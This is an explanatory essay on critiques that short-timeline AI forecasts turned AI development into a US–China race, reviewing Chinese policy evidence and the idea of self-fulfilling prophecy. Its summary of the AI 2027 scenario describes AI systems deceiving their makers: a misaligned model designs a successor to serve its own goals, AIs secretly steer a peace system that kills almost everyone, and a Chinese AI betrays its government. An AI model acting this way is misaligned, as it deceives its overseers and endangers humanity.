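# The critique that short-timeline AI forecasts turned AI into a US–China race

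## What the forecasting texts say about China

Since 2024, several widely read essays and scenarios have predicted that AI able to do most human intellectual work is only a few years away, and that the United States and China will compete to build it, with the winner gaining lasting power over the other. Three of these texts come up often: Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024; *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published in October 2024; and *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, a fictional scenario with two endings, in one of which the contest leads to human extinction.

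The forecasting texts' critics include AI safety researchers, who worry about people losing control of advanced AI; specialists on Chinese politics and technology; and AI ethics scholars, who focus on the harm that AI systems already do. Critics argue that predicting a race helped cause one, that the texts made it harder for the US and China to cooperate, and that the story of a race is useful to the AI industry, though not every critic makes all three arguments.

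### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Writers set the threshold differently, and The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a press account of *AI 2027*, calls AGI "a fuzzy term for human-level machine intelligence". Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. People with short timelines expect AGI within a few years of when they write.

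A decisive strategic advantage is a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. This idea connects the two predictions. A government that believes AGI will soon give its first owner control over everyone else has a strong reason to hurry, because coming second would be a disaster, whereas with other important technologies a country can catch up later. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes the idea, summarizes it as "whoever gets to something resembling AGI wins". The race narrative is the account of AI as a contest between the US and China that one side must win. An AGI race is more specific, because both sides must be trying to reach AGI or superintelligence first, so two countries can compete hard over chips, exports and factory robots without being in one.

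### Aschenbrenner: the United States must win

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI smarter than its makers. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his account, as reported in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, 165 pages in five chapters, and launched an AGI investment fund. Axios (2024) warned in its summary, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, that he "relies on lots of speculation and projection".

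Aschenbrenner writes that between GPT-2 and GPT-4, OpenAI's models went in four years from roughly the abilities of a preschooler to those of a smart high-schooler. Over that time, the computing power behind the models and the efficiency of their algorithms each grew by about half an order of magnitude a year, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), the abstract of a talk he gave that autumn. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about three, so the two together make a factor of about ten each year, or ten thousand over four years. He also counts "unhobbling", his word for the changes that turn a chatbot into an agent able to work on its own. He argues that four more years of the same should bring another jump of the same size, and so finds AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". His forecast depends on both the growth rates, which researchers can estimate,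 and the comparison with school ages, which is loose.

The next step in Aschenbrenner's argument is the intelligence explosion. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a company can run enormous numbers of them, and they will improve their successors much faster than people could. He thinks it is plausible that going from roughly human-level systems to substantially superhuman ones would take only months. Soon afterwards, their owner would have billions of automated scientists and engineers.

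He then asks what those scientists could do for an army. The chapter of *Situational Awareness* on China uses the 1991 Gulf War as a model. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's lead in 1991, and he concludes that it could be just as decisive. This argument depends on the rate of compression. He grants that nobody knows the limits of science or what frictions could slow it, but argues that the advantage would not need to be godlike to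 settle a war.

Nuclear weapons ordinarily protect the weaker state, because it can still retaliate when it is losing. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably remove that protection. Better sensors would find mobile launchers and the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip behind enemy lines and sabotage the nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. The leader could then destroy a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties", which is the strongest form of decisive strategic advantage.

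He was more guarded about China itself. In mid-2024 he rated Chinese language models as at best comparable with those of second-tier American laboratories, and he saw no recent breakthrough driven by Chinese researchers. He expected the danger to come when the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) "wakes up to AGI". He argued that counting China out was like counting Google out at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared and Google had not yet made a serious effort to compete.

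He saw a clear path for China to catch up by building more than the Americans and stealing their methods. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, the class that Nvidia had used for its A100, and Huawei's version seemed only two or three times worse for the money. He expected electricity, more than chips, to limit the largest computing clusters, and in a decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. The Americans were ahead in algorithms, and he thought that lead might soon be worth a cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger. But security at the laboratories was so poor that Chinese spies could take the key methods, or even the weights, the numbers that make up a finished model.

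None of this shows that the Chinese government was trying to build AGI in 2024, and Aschenbrenner does not claim it does. He predicts that the party will take notice once AI revenue explodes and software engineering begins to be automated. Until then, he wants Americans to plan "under the assumption that we will face a full-throated Chinese AGI effort", though he writes that he does not know the party's intentions. The assumption is reasonable enough as a precaution against a bad case, but by the end of the same discussion he treats the race as already under way: "The free world must prevail over the authoritarian powers in this race."

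That conclusion rests on two fears. The first is that a dictatorship could become permanent. Past tyrants depended on soldiers and police who could turn on them, but a ruler with superintelligence could have a robotic army and police programmed to obey, and lie detection good enough to find every dissenter. The second is that a tight race could lead to an accident or mass destruction. If the Americans were only two months ahead, Aschenbrenner argues, they would have to rush through the intelligence explosion without stopping to check whether they could control the systems they were building. A "healthy lead" of about two years would let them use some of that time for caution, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment.

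He wants the United States to win partly for safety reasons, because a lead would let it slow down. He calls an early safety treaty "fanciful" and would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. China would get non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. In the meantime, he wants American laboratories to lock down their secrets, build their clusters in the United States, and work with the military and the intelligence services.

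### Amodei: an "entente" of democracies

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about what could go well with AI. He prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI, and expects it to compress a century of scientific progress into a decade or so, according to Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*. A note in *AI 2027* quotes a later statement in which he expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030.

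Amodei proposes that democracies come out ahead of autocracies by forming an "entente", a coalition that would secure its own supply of chips, build quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries that supported it. Tegmark, a physicist and safety researcher, considers the strategy fundamentally flawed even from the standpoint of American security. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he writes that other supporters of the strategy call it "crush China" in private. A hostile essay in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs reduces Amodei's worldview to Good Democracies that must stop Bad Autocracies.

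That leaves out a limit Amodei has since set on the strategy. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a sequel about the dangers of AI. According to The Decoder, his central demand in it is that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The limit concerns how democracies use their lead, not whether they should seek one.

### *AI 2027*: a race, month by month

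Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, wrote *AI 2027* with the forecaster Eli Lifland; Thomas Larsen, founder of the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. Kokotajlo had worked on OpenAI's governance team and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material in a livelier style. They worked forward one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They state on its website that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal is predictive accuracy.

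The story begins with OpenBrain, a fictional version of the leading US laboratory. By late 2025 it is concentrating on AI that speeds up AI research, because it wants to win "twin arms races" against China and against its American competitors. The Chinese leadership has not yet joined the race. The General Secretary prefers factories to software and distrusts software companies. China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, made up of smuggled chips, older chips and domestic chips that are about three years behind. Its best company, DeepCent, also fictional, trails OpenBrain by about six months.

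In mid-2026 comes a chapter with the title "China Wakes Up". Hawks in the party warn that China can no longer ignore the growing race, and the General Secretary commits to the push he had tried to avoid. He nationalises AI research, begins to merge the best researchers into a collective under DeepCent, and builds a giant data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, which receives more than 80 per cent of new chips. In the authors' telling, then, the Chinese state enters a race that American companies are already running. (Alexander's own summary, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, has both governments waking up in early 2027. In the full scenario the Chinese awakening comes first.)

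More chips do not close China's gap in algorithms, so Chinese intelligence plans one large theft. In February 2027 it steals the weights of Agent-2, a model that has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. AI 2027 describes how spies use an insider's credentials to copy about 4 per cent of the model from each of some 25 servers, finishing in under two hours. The US President retaliates with cyberattacks, which do no serious immediate damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

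By August AI systems dominate AI research, and both governments have concluded that a small gap in AI will soon become a critical gap in military power. The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. American diplomats also consider an arms control treaty, but the government prefers to widen its lead. China is two months behind and has 10 per cent of the world's computing power, while American companies together have 70 per cent. It has strong reason to want a treaty, but its approaches to the Americans fail.

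Then OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the company's newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it has goals other than those its makers tried to give it. The team wants to suspend the model. Opponents reply that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is only two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. The story splits into two versions at the committee's vote, which is six to four in both.

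In the race ending, the committee lets Agent-4 continue, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. The General Secretary, as afraid of misalignment as of American power, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" The President agrees. Each country then arms itself on the advice of its AI. In 2029 they make peace through a jointly designed system that secretly serves the AIs that proposed it. In mid-2030 that system kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

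In the slowdown ending, the committee stops to investigate. Researchers shut Agent-4 down and build models whose reasoning people can read, which loses OpenBrain its lead. The President restores an advantage by shutting down the rival American projects and selling most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 per cent. In December 2027 China wants a mutual slowdown, but the two sides fail to agree on one. Two months later the Americans' AI adviser presents options that include a compromise with China, and the President chooses "We win, they lose" instead. The two sides reach a treaty in July 2028, but their AIs negotiate it and the Chinese AI betrays its own government. By 2030 a coup and elections have ended Communist Party rule, and countries are joining a world government under what AI 2027 calls "obvious US control".

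The hopeful branch is therefore also an American victory, and a hasty reader could think it is what the authors want. They deny this in the text, writing that they do not endorse many of the choices in either branch, though they think slowing down is better than racing. In his summary, Alexander says the arms race leads both countries to cut corners on safety.

### Recommending a race and depicting one

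Aschenbrenner and Amodei advise democracies to get ahead in AI and stay ahead. Kokotajlo and his co-authors depict a race that they fear, in which a dangerous system keeps running because people want to stay ahead of China. They made their own recommendations separately. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded to produce the scenario, released *AI 2040: Plan A*, and in August it published tentative proposals for slowing the leading American companies through domestic regulation.

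Because of this difference, the same criticism doesn't apply equally to each text. A critic who thinks a healthy lead is unattainable, or that seeking one is what makes the race tight, disagrees directly with Aschenbrenner. To criticize *AI 2027*, the same critic must also argue either that the scenario gets China wrong or that depicting a race makes one more likely, whatever its authors want. Still, all three texts have short timelines, and in all three, leadership in AI can decide who holds power in the world. A reader who accepted those premises from *AI 2027* but ignored its warnings would be close to Aschenbrenner's conclusion.

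When *AI 2027* was published, 2027 was its authors' modal year for AGI, the single most likely one, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" case, and wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working. Lifland likewise said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland and Kokotajlo later checked the scenario's numerical forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found progress at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent.

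In November 2026 the group sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Their main evidence is the research organisation METR's estimate of how much AI is already speeding up work at Anthropic, which they calculate to be five months ahead of the scenario.

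In the same post, they advise pausing or substantially slowing frontier development, ideally across the whole industry first and then by international agreement. They treat China as both a necessary party to that agreement and a likely thief. If an American company trains such a system soon, they write, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and perhaps the weights.

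## Whether China was racing towards AGI

Specialists on China object to the forecasting texts on factual grounds. They say the Chinese government was not trying to build AGI when American writers began to warn that it might get there first, though they accept that China competes with the United States over AI. The argument often goes wrong because people use "race" for several kinds of competition and treat evidence of one kind as proof of another.

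### Four meanings of "race"

The loosest meaning of "racing" is general technological rivalry, in which each country wants the stronger industry and less dependence on the other. Such a rivalry can go on for decades without a winner. There is plenty of evidence for it in industrial policy, export controls and official talk of competition. In DigiChina's forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, which guides Chinese policy to 2030, against six in the previous one. He also found military metaphors ("storm heavily fortified positions") and an aim to win the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition".

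Countries also compete to spread AI through their own economies and to sell it abroad. Adoption targets and market shares would show this, and China is clearly doing it. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than 700 million times, and that four of the six most used models on OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese. Developers use OpenRouter to reach many companies' models, so its ranking leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. Some American officials define winning the same way. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

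In a military arms race, each side builds AI weapons because the other does, and evidence of one would appear in doctrine and procurement. The defence publisher Janes reports that China's new Five-Year Plan prioritises the army's move towards "intelligentised" warfare, emphasising AI and autonomous systems. That supports the idea of a military competition, but it doesn't show a race towards AGI, since a drone can pick its own target without anything close to AGI.

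The forecasts' argument depends on the strictest meaning of "race", a race to AGI, because only in that kind of race could a delay of a few months be a disaster. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* makes a similar distinction between a race for world domination and the ordinary talk of an AI race that had gone on for years. To show that China was racing to AGI, one would want evidence that its leaders thought AGI was near and expected it to bring decisive power. One would also expect them to concentrate chips and researchers in a few projects, keep methods secret, and spend more than commercial returns could justify.

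### Whether a race needs a finish line

Some critics object to the word "race". In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a Lawfare article, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out that a race has a finish line. The space race had one, putting the first flag on the Moon, but countries can go on improving AI indefinitely. To turn a temporary lead into a lasting victory, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten annihilation credibly enough to force permanent submission. Arbel and Tokson think that politicians who mean this by "winning" should say so.

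Arbel and Tokson also argue that a leader in AI helps its followers advance. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The company said little about its methods, but the release showed others that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Competitors also train models on the outputs of better ones, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson concede that leaders have kept their advantage for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. They attribute this to factories and craft knowledge, which rivals cannot copy from a paper.

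They allow one possible exception, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems. Even then, they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader, and they expect the follower to catch up once its own systems begin to improve themselves.

But a follower that is catching up can still be dangerously behind. Suppose two countries' capabilities multiply by the same factor every year, and one country is six months late. If the factor is 2, the leader is always about 1.4 times ahead. If it is 100, the same six-month delay puts the leader 10 times ahead. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War relies on this kind of gap. His argument requires China to be far enough behind for long enough to lose a war, not to be shut out of superintelligence forever. In his account, the finish line is therefore the point at which the leader could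 disarm its rival. Whether that point exists depends on how much AI can accelerate research and the production of weapons.

Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, doubts that there is an AI race. He expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, much as other countries followed the United States to the atomic bomb. Sam Roggeveen discusses Wang's view in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* He adds that the order in which countries got the bomb would have mattered enormously during the Second World War, but that its importance in the Cold War is less clear. He concludes that "race" is the right word only for someone who thinks AI will matter more than nuclear weapons and that the United States and China are already in a struggle for survival.

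These arguments are about whether the first country to build AGI would dominate the other. If both governments believed it would, they would be in an AGI race even if they were wrong. So Arbel and Tokson have a case against racing, but whether China was racing depends on what its leaders believed and did.

### The specialists' case

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of advanced AI at Cambridge, set out the objection in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a paper circulating by 2025 and published as a book chapter in 2026. He writes that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he finds the stronger versions of the race story almost only in the West. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his conclusion that the real race to AGI is between "predominantly US-headquartered companies". He still thinks it plausible that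 AI could at some point let the leader keep its lead indefinitely and turn it into lasting global power.

In the second half of 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, made the case for a wider audience in The Wire China, in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon and regard current methods as a promising step that will probably fall short. They also say that it is unclear whether the top leaders want AGI as Americans usually define it, and that those leaders have not made it a national target. They see no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, and conclude that the government instead wants AI to help move the economy away from cheap exports.

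The specialists whom Yi-Ling Liu interviewed for Transformer in 2026 gave similar accounts. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. Graham Webster of Stanford sees little sign in China of the American idea that one laboratory will cross a frontier and begin a new era for humanity. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a mind that matches a human's. China's top economic planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, has likewise compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

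In the same article, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said that betting everything on ever larger models would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. China's strengths are its factories, industrial data and large supply of mid-level talent, which suit a strategy of spreading AI widely. Kyle Chan of Brookings described Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress", such as efficiency and adoption, partly because of Beijing's priorities and partly because of the industry's constraints.

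The specialists say Chinese leaders hold back both because they don't believe in AGI and because they lack chips, but their evidence doesn't show how much each reason contributes. More chips would change little if disbelief is the main reason, but could end the restraint if the main reason is the shortage.

Some prominent Chinese scientists also favor a different route to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that true AGI must have a body and interact with the physical world. On that view, money for humanoid robots is partly money for AGI. An observer who looks only for giant language models could miss such an effort, though building factory robots is hardly evidence that China is racing towards AGI.

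### What the official documents contain

The main statement of Chinese AI policy is the *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released in August 2025. The initiative, known as AI+, is a plan to use AI in nearly every field, including crop breeding, city planning, schools and care for the elderly. The State Council wants the penetration rate of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. As Liu points out, the document does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The closest passages concern new model architectures and very large computing clusters, which a laboratory would need for AGI but would also want for ordinary products.

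The Five-Year Plan followed in March 2026, and Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A sentence encouraging work on agents, robots and other kinds of AI ends by saying that the government will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The mention takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages. The blog post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* takes this brevity as a sign that the drafters didn't grasp how important AGI would be. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology who co-edited the DigiChina forum, thinks it was deliberate. She notes that the government's annual work report, which sets priorities for 2026, did not mention AGI. Beijing has in effect told researchers that AGI is worth pursuing over several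 years, and told companies not to make it their only goal.

The plan does more than promise to "explore" AGI, though critics sometimes suggest that is its only word on the subject. The English translation in Euclera's *15th Five-Year Plan* also includes a promise to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". "Build" is firmer than "explore", but the promise appears in an entry on brain science, listed after the treatment of brain diseases. The separate entry on AI covers chips, software, model design and methods for making AI easier to interpret, and doesn't mention general intelligence. The two phrases show official interest in AGI, but they fall well short of a national programme to build it first.

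Readers of the plan disagree more about how much AI in general matters to Beijing. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds the tone "remarkably subdued" for a country whose companies made seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models. Paul Triolo, who wrote the Cairo Review's criticism of the race idea, sees a "sharper, more security-driven" agenda than in the last plan, with AI at the centre of a broad industrial transformation. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* emphasises practical deployment and says Beijing treats AI like a general-purpose technology. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, argues that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology and that planners will bet heavily on it. Even those who see the most ambition describe a push for robots, chips and adoption, not a rush to build superintelligence.

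Liu's strongest claim about Chinese actions is that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which she calls a necessary condition for a serious state-led AGI effort. The plan does promise a nationwide computing network, with a platform to monitor and schedule the use of machines. But Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium explains in the DigiChina forum that the network is meant to send work to idle data centres, which local governments had built without much thought for demand. A network that shares out many small jobs does little to help one company train an enormous model. Triolo notes, however, that the planners also intend to explore building ultra-large computing clusters. If the state gave one or two laboratories most of the capacity of such clusters, Liu's claim would no longer hold.

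### Money and chips

Liu supports the claim that Chinese companies invest only a fraction of what Western laboratories do by comparing Zhipu AI with OpenAI. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from funding rounds and its stock market listing, while OpenAI received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. This is weak evidence about the two countries because Zhipu is a start-up, and much larger Chinese companies, such as Alibaba, also build models.

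National totals also show China spending less, but the ratio depends on what is counted. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* puts private American investment in AI at nearly $300 billion in 2025, and cites reports that China is preparing a $295 billion programme for AI and data centres over five years. That is $59 billion a year, or about a fifth of the American figure. But this compares a state programme with private investment and leaves out what Chinese companies spend. Graylin uses a broader American total, more than $800 billion a year in capital spending by technology companies, which would bring the share below a tenth. So "a fraction" is accurate, but anyone who gives an exact fraction should say what they are counting. A $295 billion programme would still be large by almost any other standard, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that China's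 government is merely dabbling in AI.

Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that the site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy but lacks chips. Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia, and its best ones use electricity less efficiently. This goes against Aschenbrenner's expectation that electricity would matter more than chips.

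The 7 per cent figure compares two data centres. It doesn't measure China's share of the world's computing power, because a country can spread its chips over many sites. It also isn't firm evidence of China's aims, since a government that was racing towards AGI but couldn't get the chips would build the same small data centre as one with no interest in AGI.

China's restrictions on buying American chips are among the best evidence that it was not sprinting towards AGI. In late 2025 Washington decided to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. According to Graylin, the Chinese government then required companies to get approval before buying them, and remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggested that Nvidia had sold none by the spring of 2026. A government that expected AGI in two or three years, and thought the first to get it would rule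 the world, would be very unlikely to make it harder for its own laboratories to buy the best chips available. The policy makes sense for a government that wants a strong domestic chip industry in ten years. It is also fully consistent with a slower contest for AGI.

Graylin estimates that Chinese models are two to three months behind the American frontier, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months. Distillation and published research could explain part of why the gap is so small, so it doesn't prove that anyone is racing. But it does mean that China has companies that could quickly join an AGI race if the state decided to enter one.

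### Chinese ambitions for AGI

Some of those companies already want to build AGI. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said so publicly, and Liu reports similar ambitions at Zhipu and Alibaba. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective. They also list Alibaba, along with Meta, among established companies aiming for superintelligence. By October 2025, NBC News was reporting that China had started to talk about superintelligence and that some Americans had noticed.

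The Wire China's headline, that China isn't racing but American companies are, compares a country with a group of companies. Several Chinese companies are racing too, with fewer chips and less money, and the US government is not clearly racing either. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that Washington's repeated loosening of its chip controls suggests it has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". The specialists are right that American companies are spending the most on pursuing AGI, but they hold the claim about China to a stricter standard when they ask for a state project, which the United States doesn't have either.

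Beijing also seems to have begun treating AI expertise as a national secret. Amadori and colleagues cite reports that the authorities warned leading Chinese AI researchers and executives against travelling to the United States, fearing that Americans would press them for confidential information or detain them as bargaining chips.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* describes a draft that would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology already made public through papers or open-source releases. Companies could get licences for open-source exports through a simpler process, and the commerce ministry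 said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

Rendall and colleagues had doubted that a race was under way partly because they did not yet see "the level of secrecy and technology controls" of the nuclear arms race. They were writing about both countries, and the United States had restricted chip exports for years, so they had in mind something much stricter than ordinary export controls. The Chinese draft is a step in that direction. But it leaves companies a simpler route for giving whole models away, whereas nuclear powers did not let their scientists publish bomb designs.

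Open release of models is a useful sign of whether China is racing towards AGI. A state that believed AGI would bring decisive power would stop its best laboratories from publishing their model weights, because rivals could use them at once. The State Council's AI+ instead encourages universities and companies to produce open-source AI. Chorzempa cautions that nothing in the Five-Year Plan would stop a company such as Alibaba from closing its models. If the final export rules caused the leading laboratories to close their models, the case that China had entered an AGI race would be much stronger than it was in early December 2026.

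### What follows for the forecasts

Aschenbrenner's claim about China was conditional. He wrote that the picture could start to look very different "if and when the CCP mobilizes in the race to AGI". The party's inaction in 2024 is consistent with that claim, though the specialists' evidence is sometimes taken as a refutation of it.

Aschenbrenner expected the automation of software engineering to help wake the party up to AGI. By 2026 Rendall and colleagues could write that AI coding agents had taken on a crucial role in building AI itself, which allows a first test of his conditional prediction. The results are mixed. The reported infrastructure programme and the draft export controls fit a government that is waking up, but the faint interest in AGI in the Five-Year Plan, the obstacles to buying Nvidia's chips and the continuing support for open release do not. If China still shows no sign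 of mobilising after another year or two of rapid progress, it will be fair to count the prediction as wrong.

*AI 2027* is more specific. In its scenario, China's leadership nationalises AI research and concentrates new chips at one site from mid-2026. Nothing like this was publicly visible by December. Policy was moving in nearly the opposite direction. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reads the Five-Year Plan as putting more power and resources into the hands of companies, and Graylin describes Chinese laboratories that fight one another for survival. One reply could be that events were running slower than the scenario predicted. It places nationalisation about fifteen months after its publication, and at 65 to 75 per cent of the predicted pace that would move to between December 2026 and March 2027. But that pace was measured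 from forecasts about AI progress, and there is no particular reason to expect Chinese politics to slow by the same amount.

A harder objection for the specialists is that public documents may not reveal private aims. A government with a secret AGI project would publish much the same plans as a government without one, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public". This limits what anyone can learn from the wording of a plan, but it is a weaker objection to evidence about actions. China's ruling party also uses its plans to instruct banks, local officials and companies where to put their money, so if it kept its real goal out of them, it would lose much of its usual means of mobilising the country. An effort on the scale Aschenbrenner imagines would also need an enormous number of chips in a few places, which outsiders can estimate, as Epoch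 did for Horinger. A small research group, or a plan to steal American models at the right moment, would be far easier to hide, and the public record can't rule out either.

The evidence refutes the claim that both governments were already racing to build AGI by 2024 or 2025, at least in any way that outsiders could observe. Aschenbrenner moved towards that claim, and politicians and executives have since made it without his conditions. The evidence also removes the main support for a common argument against restraint, that China will race whatever the United States does. Anyone who still believes this has to defend it as a prediction about how Chinese leaders will behave, and the specialists have shown that those leaders had other priorities and had not settled on AGI as a goal. Their choice could depend on American conduct. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race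 if the belief in a race takes hold.

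## How a forecast of a race could bring one about

Even if China is not racing towards AGI when Americans first claim that it is, Americans who believe the claim could act in ways that push China into racing. Critics call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a phrase the sociologist Robert Merton introduced in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948).

### What makes a prophecy self-fulfilling

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false description of a situation that leads people to behave in a new way, which makes the description true. In his main example, an imaginary bank in 1932 is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, the bank can't pay them all at once, and it fails. In a shorter example that is closer to AI, two nations believe that war between them is "inevitable", so each answers the other's moves with defensive moves of its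 own. Their stocks of weapons grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring it about. Merton adds that the prophet will afterwards cite events as proof of having been right from the start.

A forecast can be accurate without affecting its subject in this way. Astronomers who predict the return of Halley's comet don't change its orbit. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, as when a warning of a water shortage persuades people to use less water. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy", and most people now call it self-defeating. The race ending of *AI 2027* would be self-defeating if it frightened governments into slowing down. The scenario could also be self-fulfilling if readers remembered only the Chinese spies.

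It is hard to tell an accurate forecast from a self-fulfilling one once both have come true. Michael Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, suggests asking what would have happened if people had believed something else. If China would have stayed out of the race had American officials been confident in 2024 that it would not try to build AGI, then a forecast of a race is self-fulfilling. But if China would have joined anyway once AI became valuable enough, the forecast is simply accurate. Aschenbrenner expects China to join whatever Americans write. His critics disagree, and neither side can test what would have happened.

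Biggs changes Merton's definition in two ways. He allows the original belief to be arbitrary as well as false, meaning that a different belief would have produced a different reality. The definition can therefore cover Aschenbrenner's prediction, which was about the future and so wasn't false when he made it. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what they are doing. British drivers keep to the left because they expect everyone else to, but they know this, so he doesn't count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. By the same standard, a race between two governments that knew they were provoking each other wouldn't count. Better information about each other's original aims would not be enough to get them out of it, and they would need an agreement.

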